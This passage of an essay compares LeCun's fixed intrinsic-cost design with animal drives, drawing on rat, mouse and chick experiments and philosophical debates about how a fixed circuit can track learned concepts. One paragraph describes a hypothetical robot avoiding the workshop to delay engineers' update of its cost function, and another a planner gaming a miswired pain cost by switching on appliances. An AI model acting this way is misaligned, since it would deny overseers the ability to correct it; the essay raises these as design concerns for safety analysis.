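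The older members of the group understood the purpose of pain. They had learned which events should hurt, and some would act injured after a football tackle. In the terms of the previous section, their world model could predict when a person would be in pain, but they had no intrinsic cost attached to predictions of their own pain. This knowledge helped somewhat, but it could not protect them in the first years of life, when a child knows very little and bites its tongue. A robot with a good model of damage but no cost for it would have the same trouble, probably for longer, because nobody would watch it as parents watch a child.

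### A cue that rats had learned to avoid

In all of these cases the animal could have learned the value of a cue from its own past discomfort or relief. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, devised a test that rules this out. They placed rats in a chamber with two retractable levers. After one lever slid out, a tube delivered a little sugar water into the rat's mouth. After the other slid out, the rat got a squirt of water nearly three times as salty as the sea. The rats did not have to press anything. They soon began to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever.

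The researchers then injected the rats, which had never been short of salt, with drugs that drained sodium from their bodies. When the salt lever appeared the next day, the rats ran to it and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever. All their earlier experiences with the salt lever had been unpleasant, and they could not have discovered during the test that the salt water now tasted good, because the researchers withheld it.

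An earlier experiment from Berridge's group had found a matching change in the brain. According to the summary in *"Wanting" what was never "liked"* (Bownds, 2009), pathways in the ventral pallidum, an area beneath the striatum, fired at a cue for sugar but not at a cue for intense salt. They also fired at the salt cue the first time it appeared after sodium depletion.

An agent that stores only a learned value for each cue would struggle to reproduce this result. LeCun's critic learns from the intrinsic cost that followed earlier states. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed cost of a very salty taste is 6 − 10d, where d is the body's salt shortage on a scale from 0 to 1. During training d is always 0, so the critic learns a cost of 6 for the salt lever. When d rises to 1, the true cost of the taste falls to −4, making it a reward, but the critic has no examples from that state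 and will probably still predict 6. An agent that stored a prediction of the taste and scored it with the fixed cost formula would get −4 immediately.

The rats' brains therefore had to keep some record of what the lever predicted, separate from how bad it was. A full planner could use such a record, but a simpler mechanism would also explain the result. The lever could trigger a prediction of saltiness, which an innate circuit then compares with the rat's need for salt. The forebrain seems to be necessary for salt appetite in either case. In later work, rats whose brainstems had been disconnected from the forebrain accepted no more salt when they were depleted of it than when they were not.

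### Learning what hunger is for

Hunger may not direct feeding from the start of life, even though a rat knows what to do the first time it lacks salt. In chicks, hunger begins to control pecking at about three days. They peck at small objects from the day they hatch, but for the first few days they live off the remains of their yolk. Jerry Hogan found that during this time they peck at sand about as readily as at food, and that going without food makes no difference to how much they peck.

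Hunger begins to control a chick's pecking only after the chick has pecked at something and swallowed it, so age alone is not enough. Hogan found that swallowing sand works as well as swallowing food. The chick seems to learn that pecking gets things into its stomach. It learns the difference between food and sand separately, from what happens in its body after a meal. So the chick hatches with a pecking movement, a preference for small things to peck at and a hunger mechanism, and experience connects them.

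W. G. Hall and colleagues found a comparable gap in rats. For roughly the first ten days after birth, a pup that has been kept from its mother attaches to a nipple no faster than one that has just fed. Even at weaning, young rats deprived of food for the first time did not respond by going to where they knew there was food. They began to do so after they had eaten while deprived. In the same series of experiments, rats had to learn about thirst in a similar way.

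Hunger and thirst regions in the hypothalamus of newborn mice already respond differently to starvation and dehydration, so the sensors don't explain why pups cannot look for food and water separately until much later. Very young rat pups also swallow more milk when they are deprived, if someone drips it into their mouths. The need affects the reflex from the beginning, but the animal has to learn that the feeling is a reason to go somewhere and eat.

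The mice that ate "without training" when their AgRP neurons were stimulated had never experienced the stimulation before, but they were adults that had eaten when hungry all their lives. The stimulation could have triggered a habit they had already learned in response to that signal. The experiments show that activating these neurons is enough to make an experienced mouse eat, but they don't establish how much of the connection between the neurons and eating was present at birth.

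Even adult rats must learn how valuable a new food is when they are hungry. In a standard experiment on incentive learning, well-fed rats learn to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. The experimenter then makes them hungry and lets them press the lever without delivering any food. Hungry rats press no more than fed ones unless they have previously eaten that food while hungry. Steven Byrnes's *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* compares this finding with the salt experiment because the two appear to contradict each other. A new bodily need transforms the value of a cue in the salt experiment but does not change the value of an action in the lever experiment.

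Part of the difference may lie in what the experiments measured, since approaching a lever that signals salt is a simpler response than pressing one to get food. Animals also detect sodium and calories differently. The tongue has receptors for sodium, so an innate circuit can identify it as soon as it is in the mouth, and an animal that predicts the taste is also predicting what will correct the deficit. The tongue has no receptor that measures calories. Sweetness is a rough guide, but for many foods the gut provides the evidence only some minutes after the animal swallows, and the animal then has to work out which food was responsible.

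## Whether innate drives are really fixed

LeCun modelled his immutable intrinsic cost on animal drives, which do change. "Immutable" could mean that a drive is unaffected by learning, stays the same as the animal grows up, keeps the same strength from moment to moment, or can't be altered by anything outside the animal. LeCun rules out changes to a drive from learning or from outside, but lets the configurator vary its weight from moment to moment. He doesn't discuss growing up, which a robot would do only if its engineers arranged it.

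### Learning in the hypothalamus

Mating and fighting are standard examples of instinct, and in mice both depend on a small cluster of cells in the lower part of the hypothalamus. The review *Ventromedial Nucleus of the Hypothalamus Neurons Under the Magnifying Glass* reports that when researchers activated these cells with light, male mice attacked females and inanimate objects as well as other males. Silencing the cells reduced attacks.

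In *Social behaviour shapes hypothalamic neural ensemble representations of conspecific sex*, Remedios, Kennedy and colleagues (2017) found that this circuit doesn't distinguish males from females the first time a mouse meets them, which suggests that it isn't completely hardwired. They fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of adult males that had never met an adult from outside their own litter. On each of three days, they put five females and five males into each mouse's cage, one at a time, for two or three minutes each.

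On the first day, male and female visitors activated many of the same cells in the resident mice, and the residents rarely mounted or attacked them. By the third day, the correlation between the two patterns of activity had fallen almost to zero. A simple classifier could then identify a visitor's sex from the pattern within three seconds, with nearly 100% accuracy. The patterns never separated in two of the seven mice, and those two never mounted or attacked a visitor.

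When the experimenters held each visitor by the tail, so that the resident could only sniff it, the patterns still overlapped after three days. But half an hour with a female was enough to separate them. In a group without microscopes, all four males that had spent half an hour with a female attacked a male the next day, while none of eight inexperienced males did.

The samples are small, and the recordings don't show where the learning took place. Remedios and colleagues acknowledge that the change may have begun in areas that send input to the cells. The amygdala is a plausible source, since *Neural and Hormonal Control of Sexual Behavior* reports that experience also shapes how its medial part responds to male and female cues. The circuits that the cells send output to may still be hardwired. In *A circuit that integrates drive state and social contact to gate mating* (Salay, Tsao and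 Anderson, 2025), stimulating a different group of hypothalamic cells made male mice mount even three-dimensional dummies. So a male may be born with the urge and the movements and learn which animals to direct them at, much as a chick learns what pecking is for.

Learning can also connect these cells to actions that have nothing to do with instinct. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* describes an experiment in which male mice learned to poke their noses into a hole for the chance to attack another mouse. The cells hardly responded to the poke early in training. Once the mice had learned the task, the cells became more active before, during and after the poke.

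Byrnes can accommodate some of this because he distinguishes learning algorithms from hardwired rules that adjust a single setting, such as making an animal more aggressive each time it wins a fight. A learning algorithm can end up in an astronomical number of states, depending on what it experiences. He expects to find little or no learning of that kind in the hypothalamus, but many hardwired rules that adjust a setting. Salt appetite seems to follow one of these rules, since rats that have run short of sodium several times later drink more salt water, even when they don't need it.

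An engineer could safely copy a rule like that. Suppose a robot's battery cost begins to rise when the charge falls below 20%, and each time the battery runs flat the threshold goes up by five percentage points, to a maximum of 50%. The cost changes with experience, but it has only seven possible settings, and the engineer can test them all before selling the robot. Remedios and colleagues recorded a more extensive change. Of the cells that preferred one sex on the third day, a quarter had responded to both sexes on the first day and almost half to neither. This looks more like learning than adjusting a setting, at least if the change originated in the hypothalamus.

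### Growing up

Puberty changes the sex drive on a largely genetic schedule. In 2003 two research groups identified people who had not gone through puberty because of mutations in a single gene, which encodes the receptor for kisspeptin. Kisspeptin prompts the hypothalamus to release the hormone that activates the reproductive system. Experience cannot substitute for that signal, although doctors can replace the missing hormones.

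Development can reverse what an animal learns from pain. Regina Sullivan and colleagues gave rat pups a mild electric shock whenever they smelled a particular odour. Pups younger than about ten days reacted to the shock but afterwards approached the odour, while older pups avoided it. This is probably because a mother rat sometimes steps on her newborns, and a pup that learned to avoid her smell would starve. The amygdala does not take part in learning to link an odour with a shock until the pup is about ten days old.

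A designer could make an intrinsic cost change over time by including the agent's age as an input. Byrnes suggests that an agent may need curiosity only early in training, before it has learned that seeking information is useful. The curiosity term could fade over the first year without any change to the formula.

### Hunger and pain from one moment to the next

Drives also change each other's strength within hours. In 2018 Amber Alhadeff, Nicholas Betley and colleagues injected the paws of mice with an irritant that causes a sharp pain at first and a longer inflammatory pain minutes later. Mice that had gone without food for a day reacted normally to the first pain but licked their paws much less during the second. The researchers traced the effect to the AgRP hunger neurons, which connect to a pain relay in the brainstem. A starving animal can therefore look for food despite an old injury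 while still reacting to a new one.

Social drives vary as well. Ishii, Hashikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Post-ejaculatory inhibition of female sexual drive via heterogeneous neuronal ensembles*, linked the fall in females' sexual drive after mating to cells at the front of the hypothalamus. Zhao, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior*, found that a short period alone increases social behaviour in mice, though the effect depends on their sex and the context.

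None of this requires the cost function to change. As a made-up example, suppose the cost of an inflammatory pain is p(1 − 0.5h), where p is the pain's intensity from 0 to 10 and h is the animal's hunger from 0 to 1. The same formula then gives a pain of 8 a cost of 8 after a meal (h = 0) and 4 during starvation (h = 1).

In LeCun's design, such variation comes from the configurator, which could in principle turn pain down when it interferes with a task. In the mouse, hunger neurons turn pain down, and they respond mainly to the state of the body and the prospect of food. An engineer who wanted to protect an agent's pain signal from task demands in a similar way could hardwire the interactions between drives and give the configurator no access to them. The brain's protection is incomplete, though, because learned expectations also affect pain, which is how a placebo can relieve it.

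### Drugs that change appetite

Millions of people now deliberately reduce one of their innate drives, hunger, with drugs. After a meal, the gut releases glucagon-like peptide 1 (GLP-1), a hormone that helps control blood sugar and reduces appetite. It lasts only a couple of minutes in the blood. Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, activates the same receptors, including some in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but lasts about a week.

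In a 2017 experiment by John Blundell and colleagues, 30 people with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and could then eat as much as they liked. They ate 24% less than they did on a placebo, and reported less hunger and fewer cravings. In a 2021 trial of 1,961 adults, John Wilding and colleagues found that people taking the drug lost 14.9% of their body weight in 68 weeks, while those taking a placebo lost 2.4%. A year after stopping the drug, participants had regained about two thirds of the weight they had lost.

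The weight regain suggests that the drug leaves the appetite circuit largely unchanged but gives it a false signal, similar to the one that follows a meal. A ban on modifying the intrinsic cost would not prevent this kind of interference. If someone wired a robot's battery gauge to read 90%, the robot would stop looking for its charger even though its cost function was unchanged. To make a drive immutable in practice, an engineer would also have to protect the sensors and learned modules that supply its inputs.

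People who take semaglutide to reduce their appetite usually have good reasons, since their appetite conflicts with other things they want, such as living longer. They can do this because the brain's drives can be altered by drugs, which also makes it possible for people to alter their drives with heroin.

### Is the intrinsic cost like the amygdala?

LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, but the amygdala is best known for learning, which the intrinsic cost is never supposed to do. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone just before a mild shock, and after a few repetitions it freezes at the tone alone. *Fear Learning* (Palchaudhuri, Osypenko and Schneggenburger, 2022) reviews how this learning changes the connections that carry signals into the amygdala.

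Such a connection can strengthen when the cells on both sides of it are active at the same time, which neuroscientists call Hebbian plasticity. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a study in which this was necessary for rats to learn about a threat. In that study, it was sufficient under moderate training only if the brain's neuromodulatory systems, which broadcast chemical signals such as noradrenaline, were also active. The amygdala therefore seems to need a signal from other parts of the brain that something important has happened. LeCun's critic likewise needs training targets from the intrinsic cost.

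A woman known as SM has a rare genetic disease that destroyed the amygdala on both sides of her brain. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues showed her coloured slides and followed one colour with a loud horn. Her skin reacted to the horn, as other people's does. She could also say which colour came before it, but her skin never came to react to that colour. She had the innate response and knew which colour predicted the horn, but lacked the learned anticipation that normally connects the two.

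SM has shown no fear of snakes, spiders or haunted houses. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked her and two other people with the same kind of damage to take a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocation. All three had panic attacks. Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"* reported that the result contradicted a long-standing assumption about the amygdala. Only three of the study's 12 healthy participants panicked, and the review *Carbon Dioxide Inhalation* confirms that healthy people rarely have a full panic attack in such tests.

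A suffocation alarm is a good example of an intrinsic cost, since it detects a chemical in the body and needs no concept of drowning or smoke. It evidently works without an amygdala, though the amygdala probably contributes in an intact brain. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* cites a proposal that the response depends on a network that includes the amygdala, the hypothalamus and parts of the brainstem. According to *Estrogens, age, and, neonatal stress*, some amygdala cells detect carbon dioxide directly, but they are roughly ten times less sensitive than the main sensor in the brainstem.

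The amygdala therefore resembles LeCun's critic more than his intrinsic cost, and LeCun himself attributes fear to structures like the critic. The comparison with the intrinsic cost is partly right, since the medial amygdala relays smell signals that trigger innate mating and defence, but even there experience changes the responses.

Byrnes places the counterpart of the intrinsic cost in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A cost that trains everything else has to give useful scores before any training, and these areas work at birth, when he thinks the cortex and amygdala still produce mostly noise. The hypothalamus and brainstem also have their own sensors for the state of the body. Asterisk also cites a 2023 finding by Fei Chen and colleagues that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Evolution would need many specialised parts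 to build many specialised circuits, whereas a learning system can repeat the same parts. This evidence is indirect, because a circuit made of unusual cells may still learn.

### Should an engineer make the cost immutable?

The best reason to lock the intrinsic cost is that a capable agent might otherwise change it. LeCun's planner offers some protection, because it scores each predicted state with the current cost function. If a robot considers setting its battery cost to zero, it predicts a future with a flat battery, and the current function still gives that future a bad score.

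The critic doesn't offer this protection, because it learns from the costs recorded in memory. Suppose a software fault sets the battery cost to zero for a day. The memory fills with zeros, and the critic learns that whatever the robot did before the fault leads to very low costs. The robot would then favor those actions. A lock that also covered the recorded costs would prevent this. It would also make testing more useful, since engineers don't have to recheck a fixed function after every day of learning.

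The main argument against locking the intrinsic cost is that it also preserves mistakes, such as a pain term that ignores silent distress. LeCun might answer that the trainable part of the cost can make up for such mistakes. But a critic that learns only to predict the intrinsic cost will learn its errors too, so if the pain term gives silent distress a 0, the critic will learn to predict 0.

LeCun also mentions training part of the critic by watching experts and inferring their goals. A robot that had watched nurses might learn a separate term that gives silent distress a 6. This would correct its behaviour without changing the intrinsic cost, but the robot's kindness would then depend on a trainable function, which making the intrinsic cost immutable was meant to avoid.

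An engineer could instead lock the cost against changes by the agent and its training, while letting authorised people replace it. That seems the better rule, but Byrnes's critique of LeCun's paper notes that instrumental convergence also gives an agent a reason to stop others from changing what it wants. Suppose engineers plan to extend the pain term to silent distress. The robot predicts that after the update it will leave its charger more often to help people, which would raise its total cost over the next month from 100 to 130, as measured by its present cost function. If it plans a month ahead, it will prefer any plan that delays the update, such as staying out of the workshop.

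## The grounding problem: how a fixed circuit can respond to a learned concept

Locking or updating a robot's pain term helps only if the term responds to pain, which could mean several things. The circuit might fire whenever somebody is in pain. Evolution or an engineer might have put it there to detect pain, however well it does so. Or it might steer the agent towards relieving pain, whatever makes it fire. These can differ even in a smoke alarm, which is meant to detect fires but also goes off for burnt toast, and sends people out of the building in both cases.

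### The frog and the moving dot

Philosophers usually discuss such differences using the example of a frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while they used magnets to slide objects across the frog's view. One group of fibres responded when a small dark object with a curved edge entered their part of the view, and usually kept responding if the object stopped there. These fibres did not respond to a long straight edge.

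The researchers also waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. These fibres stayed silent, but responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. The response disappeared if the object moved together with the photograph. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

A frog will starve among insects that don't move, and it will leap at any small object that moves like an insect. Some fibres in its optic nerve fire for small, dark, moving things. Evolution presumably favoured these fibres because such things were usually food. The frog aims its tongue at the moving thing whether or not it is edible.

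Jerry Fodor showed that if a circuit refers to whatever makes it fire, it can never be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of somebody who sees crumpled paper blowing down a street and takes it for a cat. If the person's "cat" state refers to whatever causes it, then it refers to cats or crumpled paper, and the person was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, after the "or". On this view, a robot's pain term that fires at a scream on television would also be right, because it would refer to "pain or television".

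An obvious remedy is to appeal to the circuit's purpose and say that a frog's snap is about flies because evolution selected it for catching them. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor argues that selection cannot settle the matter. Suppose that every fly in a frog's pond is a small, dark, moving dot, and every such dot is a fly. Snapping at flies and snapping at dots then help the frog equally, so natural selection seems to give no reason to call the circuit a fly detector instead of a dot detector.

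Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. His test case was a kind of marine bacterium that contains tiny magnets. These pull it towards magnetic north, which in its habitat means down into the oxygen-free mud it needs. A person with a bar magnet can lead the bacterium up into oxygen-rich water, which kills it. This looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north, and Dretske saw no way to choose between the two.

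Dretske proposed that a creature can represent a distant thing only if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. For example, a robot might learn to recognise pain from screams, then from a limp, then from a sudden silence. No fixed list of sensory patterns would cover everything that could trigger the robot's internal state for pain, so pain itself is the best candidate for what that state represents. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is finite after all. The proposal also seems to imply that an innate sensory system can never be wrong, and Dretske later dropped it as a general requirement.

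Ruth Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at the part of the animal that uses it. The frog's snapping mechanism fed its ancestors only when the signal coincided with food, so for Millikan the signal means "frog food here", even though frogs can't see whether something is nutritious. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Pietroski objected with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation makes kimu enjoy the sight of red. Every morning they climb a hill to see the sunrise, and so they avoid predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, their signal for red means that there are no predators nearby. But the kimu would also eagerly approach a red flag planted among the predators.

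Karen Neander ties a sensory signal's meaning to the features that evolution selected the sensory system to respond to. On her account, the frog's signal means "something small, dark and moving", because evolution cannot select for a sensitivity to nutrition that no frog's eye ever had. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore seen it correctly, even though the pellet doesn't nourish it. But a frog with damage to its thalamus may snap at an experimenter's hand, which is a perceptual error.

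Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports a consensus that none of the earlier answers is convincing, and offers another. An engineer can leave the dispute open, because Millikan and Neander agree about what the frog will do. Suppose a robot's pain term responds to screams. If it responds to a scream on television, Millikan's approach would probably classify the response as a false alarm about pain, and Neander's as a correct report of a scream. The robot rushes to the television either way. Neander's description is more useful for predicting what the robot will do in a new house, and Millikan's for deciding whether that behavior is desirable.

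### Harnad's symbol grounding problem

Stevan Harnad posed a problem with a similar name in 1990, asking how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from what people read into them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his illustration, in which somebody who knows no language tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never reaches the things they stand for.

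Harnad proposed connecting a small set of basic symbols to perception. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises it, the senses first produce representations that resemble the input, and the system then reduces these to the features that distinguish one category from another. The reduced representations give the basic symbols their meaning, and the rest of the language comes from combining those symbols.

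Coelho Mollo and Millière ask the same question about the lists of numbers inside language models. They distinguish five notions of grounding and take the central one to be reference, the connection between an internal state and the thing in the world it is about. They argue that some language models can have this connection, and that neither a body nor a camera is necessary or sufficient for it.

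A robot could solve Harnad's problem and still have a useless pain term. Suppose it has watched people for years, and its latent state carries excellent information about who is in pain. Its representations are then about the world in any sense Harnad could require. But that information is somewhere among hundreds of unlabelled numbers, and the fixed pain term still has to be connected to it. Harnad's problem is how to link a symbol to the world, whereas this one is how to link two parts of the same agent. The two are easy to confuse because Byrnes calls the second "a kind of symbol grounding problem".

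### The argument

The problem can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. People, animals and robots learn many of their concepts.
2. Nobody can know in advance where a learned concept will be in the learned representation, or what form it will take there.
3. To respond to a concept, a fixed circuit needs either a known place to connect to or a signal that finds the concept.
4. Some innate drives nevertheless respond to learned concepts.
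5. So some mechanism must use a signal to connect fixed circuits to learned concepts.

Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025) illustrates the problem with an insult. An acquaintance, Rita, says something about politics that seems to imply that Byrnes is stupid. He thinks that people have an innate drive to feel liked and admired, with a circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. But to understand Rita's remark, he needs learned concepts of Rita, politics, grammar and what people imply without saying it. His understanding is a particular pattern of activity in his cortex, which somehow has to affect the circuit. Genetic wiring between those neurons and the drive can't explain how, because it was set before there was a pattern for "Rita thinks I'm stupid".

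Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that genes and engineers face the same obstacle. If an engineer wants an AI to value trees, they probably can't write a program before training that will look inside the trained network and count the trees it believes exist. Turner infers that genes likewise can't specify a circuit that fires only when a person is thinking about death. He says the same about thoughts of seeking power, cheating on a partner or being scammed.

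Sensory inputs are different, because they reach the brain along routes that development lays down. Turner's example is a detector for cute faces that connects to cells in the retina and triggers a reward. Such routes can be precise. Lettvin and colleagues cut the optic nerve in a few frogs and waited about three months. The nerve's fibres, about half a million in no particular order, grew back to the brain regions where they had ended before. The four main types of fibre also returned to their own separate layers, although the new map was less sharp than the original.

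Turner concludes that genes hardwire fairly simple machinery and that most human values arise from it indirectly. Byrnes expects that evolution built many specific circuits for social life. Both deny that a hardwired circuit can simply connect to the place where the brain will later store the relevant learned concept.

### One wire and two training runs

The simplest world model that shows the problem has a latent state of two numbers. Suppose a robot's surroundings vary in only two ways, how much pain the nearest person is in and how loud the room is, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, an engineer decides that the first number will mean pain and gives the robot a fixed cost of ten times that number:

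C(z) = 10 × z₁

In the first training run, the engineer is lucky, and the encoder stores pain first and noise second. The second run starts from different random settings, and the encoder stores them in the opposite order.

| Situation | Pain | Noise | State, run 1 | Cost, run 1 | State, run 2 | Cost, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person lies trapped and silent | 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 9 | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 |
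| A person happily runs a blender | 0 | 0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0 | (0.8, 0) | 8 |

After the first run, the robot helps the trapped person. After the second run, its cost function is identical, but it now gives far more weight to the blender.

The second model predicts just as well as the first. Suppose both have learned that freeing the person halves the pain and leaves the noise unchanged. The first predicts (0.45, 0.1) and the second predicts (0.1, 0.45). If the pain falls to 0.4, each prediction is off by 0.05 in one number, so each squared error is 0.0025. The errors will match in every other situation too, because swapping the two numbers, like a rotation, leaves distances unchanged. An engineer therefore could not tell the robots apart by their training error alone.

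Training may also reverse a number's sign, so that more pain gives a lower value. If all eight arrangements of order and sign are equally likely, the cost reads noise or its negative in four of them, pain with the correct sign in two, and the negative of pain in two. In those last two, the robot would prefer people to suffer.

A rotation can do subtler damage. Suppose the first number becomes pain minus noise, divided by √2, like the mixed cup and knife positions described earlier. The silent, trapped person now produces a cost of about 5.7, so the term seems to work. But if a blender raises the noise to 0.9, the cost falls to zero. A planner could discover this too, and learn to turn on appliances when someone is in pain.

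A cost wired directly to a microphone would measure loudness after every training run. Turner thinks genes can make this kind of connection. But no instrument measures another person's pain.

### Can anyone predict where a concept will be?

The first premise is that people and animals learn many of their concepts. One objection is that some concepts are innate. But even learned concepts do not form in random parts of the brain. Writing is too recent for evolution to have prepared a circuit for it, yet in most people who can read, including readers of French and Chinese, roughly the same small region on the underside of the left hemisphere comes to respond to written words. Such regularities might make it possible for genes to connect a drive to the region where a useful concept usually forms.

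Turner considered the possibility that a brain might learn to detect edges first, then shapes, then people, each in a fairly predictable place relative to the last. But Turner objected that the brains of people born blind are organized very differently. A circuit wired to the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, yet they care about others as much as anyone else.

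That objection is weaker than it looks. One reader replied that a difference in the brain's physical layout is weak evidence that the algorithm has changed. The layout may also change less than Turner supposed, since blind people seem to read Braille with roughly the same region that sighted people use to read print.

The bigger difficulty is that knowing the region is not precise enough. The region for written words contains millions of neurons, and its location does not show which of them respond to "hunger" and which to "hanger". A drive that reacts to Rita's remark must respond to the right pattern within the right region. If it were wired to the region as a whole, it would react to almost anything anybody said.

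Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance that evolution had found a way to detect thoughts about other people. Turner then gave an 8% chance that genes can access several interesting kinds of thought, lowered it to 3% in August 2022, and raised it to 30% in October 2024. The increase followed the invention of gradient routing, a training method that confines what a network learns from chosen data to a chosen part of the network. Turner doesn't know whether genes do anything similar in the cortex.

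Engineers can set aside part of a robot's latent state for a concept before training starts, so they know where to connect the wire. If people label enough scenes as "somebody is in pain" or "nobody is in pain", training can store what it learns from those labels in that part. This is an exception to the second premise, but it requires people to supply labels, which do the same job as the signal in the third premise. The connection may also fail later if the representation keeps changing as the robot learns.

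### Other ways of finding a concept

The third premise offers only two options, a known place or a signal. In the discussion of Turner's argument, readers suggested several others.

One reader suggested finding a concept by examples. If genes encoded a handful of pictures of trees, a circuit could wait until the brain had developed and then search for the neuron that responded most to all of them. The reader thought genes might encode a set of conditions that only one concept satisfies, rather than actual pictures. Death, for instance, follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves a person unable to do anything. Turner answered that many of the concepts in such conditions are just as hard for genes to access.

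Examples are more practical for an engineer, and they solve the problem of the swapped numbers. Suppose the engineer stores a scene with pain 1 and noise 0, and the cost rises as the current state gets closer to that scene's state. The encoder from the first run turns the stored scene into (1, 0), and the one from the second run turns it into (0, 1). In both cases, the state for the silent, trapped person is 0.14 away from the stored scene's state, so both robots respond the same way.

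However, a person screaming in pain (pain 0.9, noise 0.9) is at a distance of 0.91 from the stored scene, almost as far as a silent, empty room, which is at a distance of 1. This is because the cost depends on quiet as well as pain. A second stored scene, with screaming, would fix this mistake, but real scenes differ in far more than two ways. And if every stored scene shows an adult, the examples fit "adult in pain" and "human in pain" equally well (Fodor's disjunction problem again), so the robot may ignore a child in pain.

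Another reader argued that evolution hardly had a problem to solve, because animals had circuits for regulating their bodies long before they had a cortex. When the cortex evolved, it received signals from those circuits, such as those for a racing heart or an empty stomach, and learned to predict them. If you imagine a stranger with a knife, your body starts to react because you have associated armed strangers with fear since you first learned the concept. Turner agreed that the older circuits matter, but asked for evidence that this method works for abstract concepts.

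All of these proposals use a signal from stored examples, a set of conditions or the body to find the concept. So they support the third premise, which is close to true by definition. A drive could also work without the concept. The frog needs no concept of food to snap at dots, and snapping works well enough in a pond where most dots are flies.

### Do innate drives respond to learned concepts?

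The argument depends on the fourth premise, that at least some innate drives respond to learned concepts, because there would be no puzzle if every drive worked like the frog's snap.

Fear of death is a doubtful example of a hardwired response to a learned concept, because anyone who has plans, enjoys things and dislikes pain can work out that death would be bad for them. One of Turner's critics in the discussion thought that evolution might still have tied fear to the concept. Another participant replied that people would also hate to have an arm turned into a balloon animal, and evolution surely did not prepare them for that. Adults often have to tell small children that death is different from a long sleep, which also suggests that the fear depends on what children learn.

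Byrnes has better evidence for the drive to feel liked and admired. Children want admiration from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing else. Adults want it from people who can do little for them. Byrnes says he would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to hear the same of an obscure official, even if the official could do more for his career. He also thinks the desire exists in every culture but is almost absent in some psychopaths, a pattern more like variation in pain sensitivity than variation in a useful habit that everyone learns.

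None of this is conclusive. A baby depends on the goodwill of adults for food, warmth and relief from pain, so it could learn to value their approval very early. Learned values can also outlast their usefulness, as when a rich miser keeps saving. A critic trained on the baby's other drives might then produce much of what Byrnes describes, including pleasure at Tom Hanks's approval.

The salt-lever experiment described earlier provides firmer evidence for a simpler version of the claim. An innate need for sodium changed how rats responded to the lever, even though genes could not have encoded a retractable metal lever. Mice's hunger neurons responded faster to chocolate with experience, which also supports this version.

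That is enough to conclude that some bridging mechanism exists. But a lever is much simpler to recognise than an insult, so a mechanism that connects a need to a lever may not be able to connect a drive to what Rita thinks. The case for a bridge to abstract social concepts depends on Byrnes's weaker evidence.

### Why a learning algorithm needs a target

Readers with a background in machine learning may think this problem is minor. A neural network learns to recognise cats without anyone telling it where to store their features, so a learning algorithm should also be able to find the link between a drive and a concept.

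Byrnes answers that the algorithm would need a ground-truth signal, which indicates, at least some of the time, what the right answer was. A network that learns to recognise cats has one because somebody labelled the pictures. If the brain learns to connect insults to a drive, some part of it has to signal that an insult has just happened, and that ability was what needed explaining.

The two-number robot shows how much depends on this signal. Suppose the engineer replaces the fixed wire with a small readout that multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights until the output matches a target. If the target is the person's actual pain, the weights become (1, 0) after the first run and (0, 1) after the second, so the silent, trapped person gets a score of 0.9 both times despite the swap.

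Now suppose the only available target is the loudness of the room. The weights become (0, 1) after the first run and (1, 0) after the second, and the trapped person gets a score of 0.1 both times. Learning has again handled the swap perfectly, but it has built a noise detector. More data or a better algorithm would only make it detect noise more accurately.

The agent's other drives could supply a target instead. If people in pain tend to forget to charge the robot, its critic will learn that human pain predicts a flat battery, and the robot will have a reason to help. It would lose that reason if its owners installed an automatic charger. An agent that learns this way cares about other people's pain only as far as that pain affects its own costs.

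Evolution has also had hundreds of millions of years to search for a link, but natural selection can preserve a wire only if it does the same useful thing in the offspring as in the parent. Suppose each brain stores its concept of pain in one of 192 places, chosen at random. A mutation that connected a drive to the right place in one animal would do so in only about one in 192 of its descendants. Selection can, however, favour wires that begin at the eyes, the ears or the stomach, because those are in the same place in every generation. If such a wire carries a crude but useful signal, the animal's learning can use that signal as a target.

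## The objection that some concepts are innate

The argument for a grounding problem started from the premise that people, animals and robots learn many of their concepts. Some evolutionary psychologists start instead from innate drives. They argue that if these drives respond to snakes, rivals and children, then brains must have some innate concept of each.

The innate part of a brain could be much simpler than a concept. If a monkey that had never been outside a laboratory had an innate concept of a snake, it would recognise many kinds of snake and could use that knowledge in a plan, for example by avoiding a hole that a snake had just entered. If it had only an innate detector, a fixed circuit would respond to long, wavy shapes, including a garden hose. If it had an innate learning bias, it might ignore snakes at first but learn to fear them more easily than it would flowers.

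### Drives need something to value

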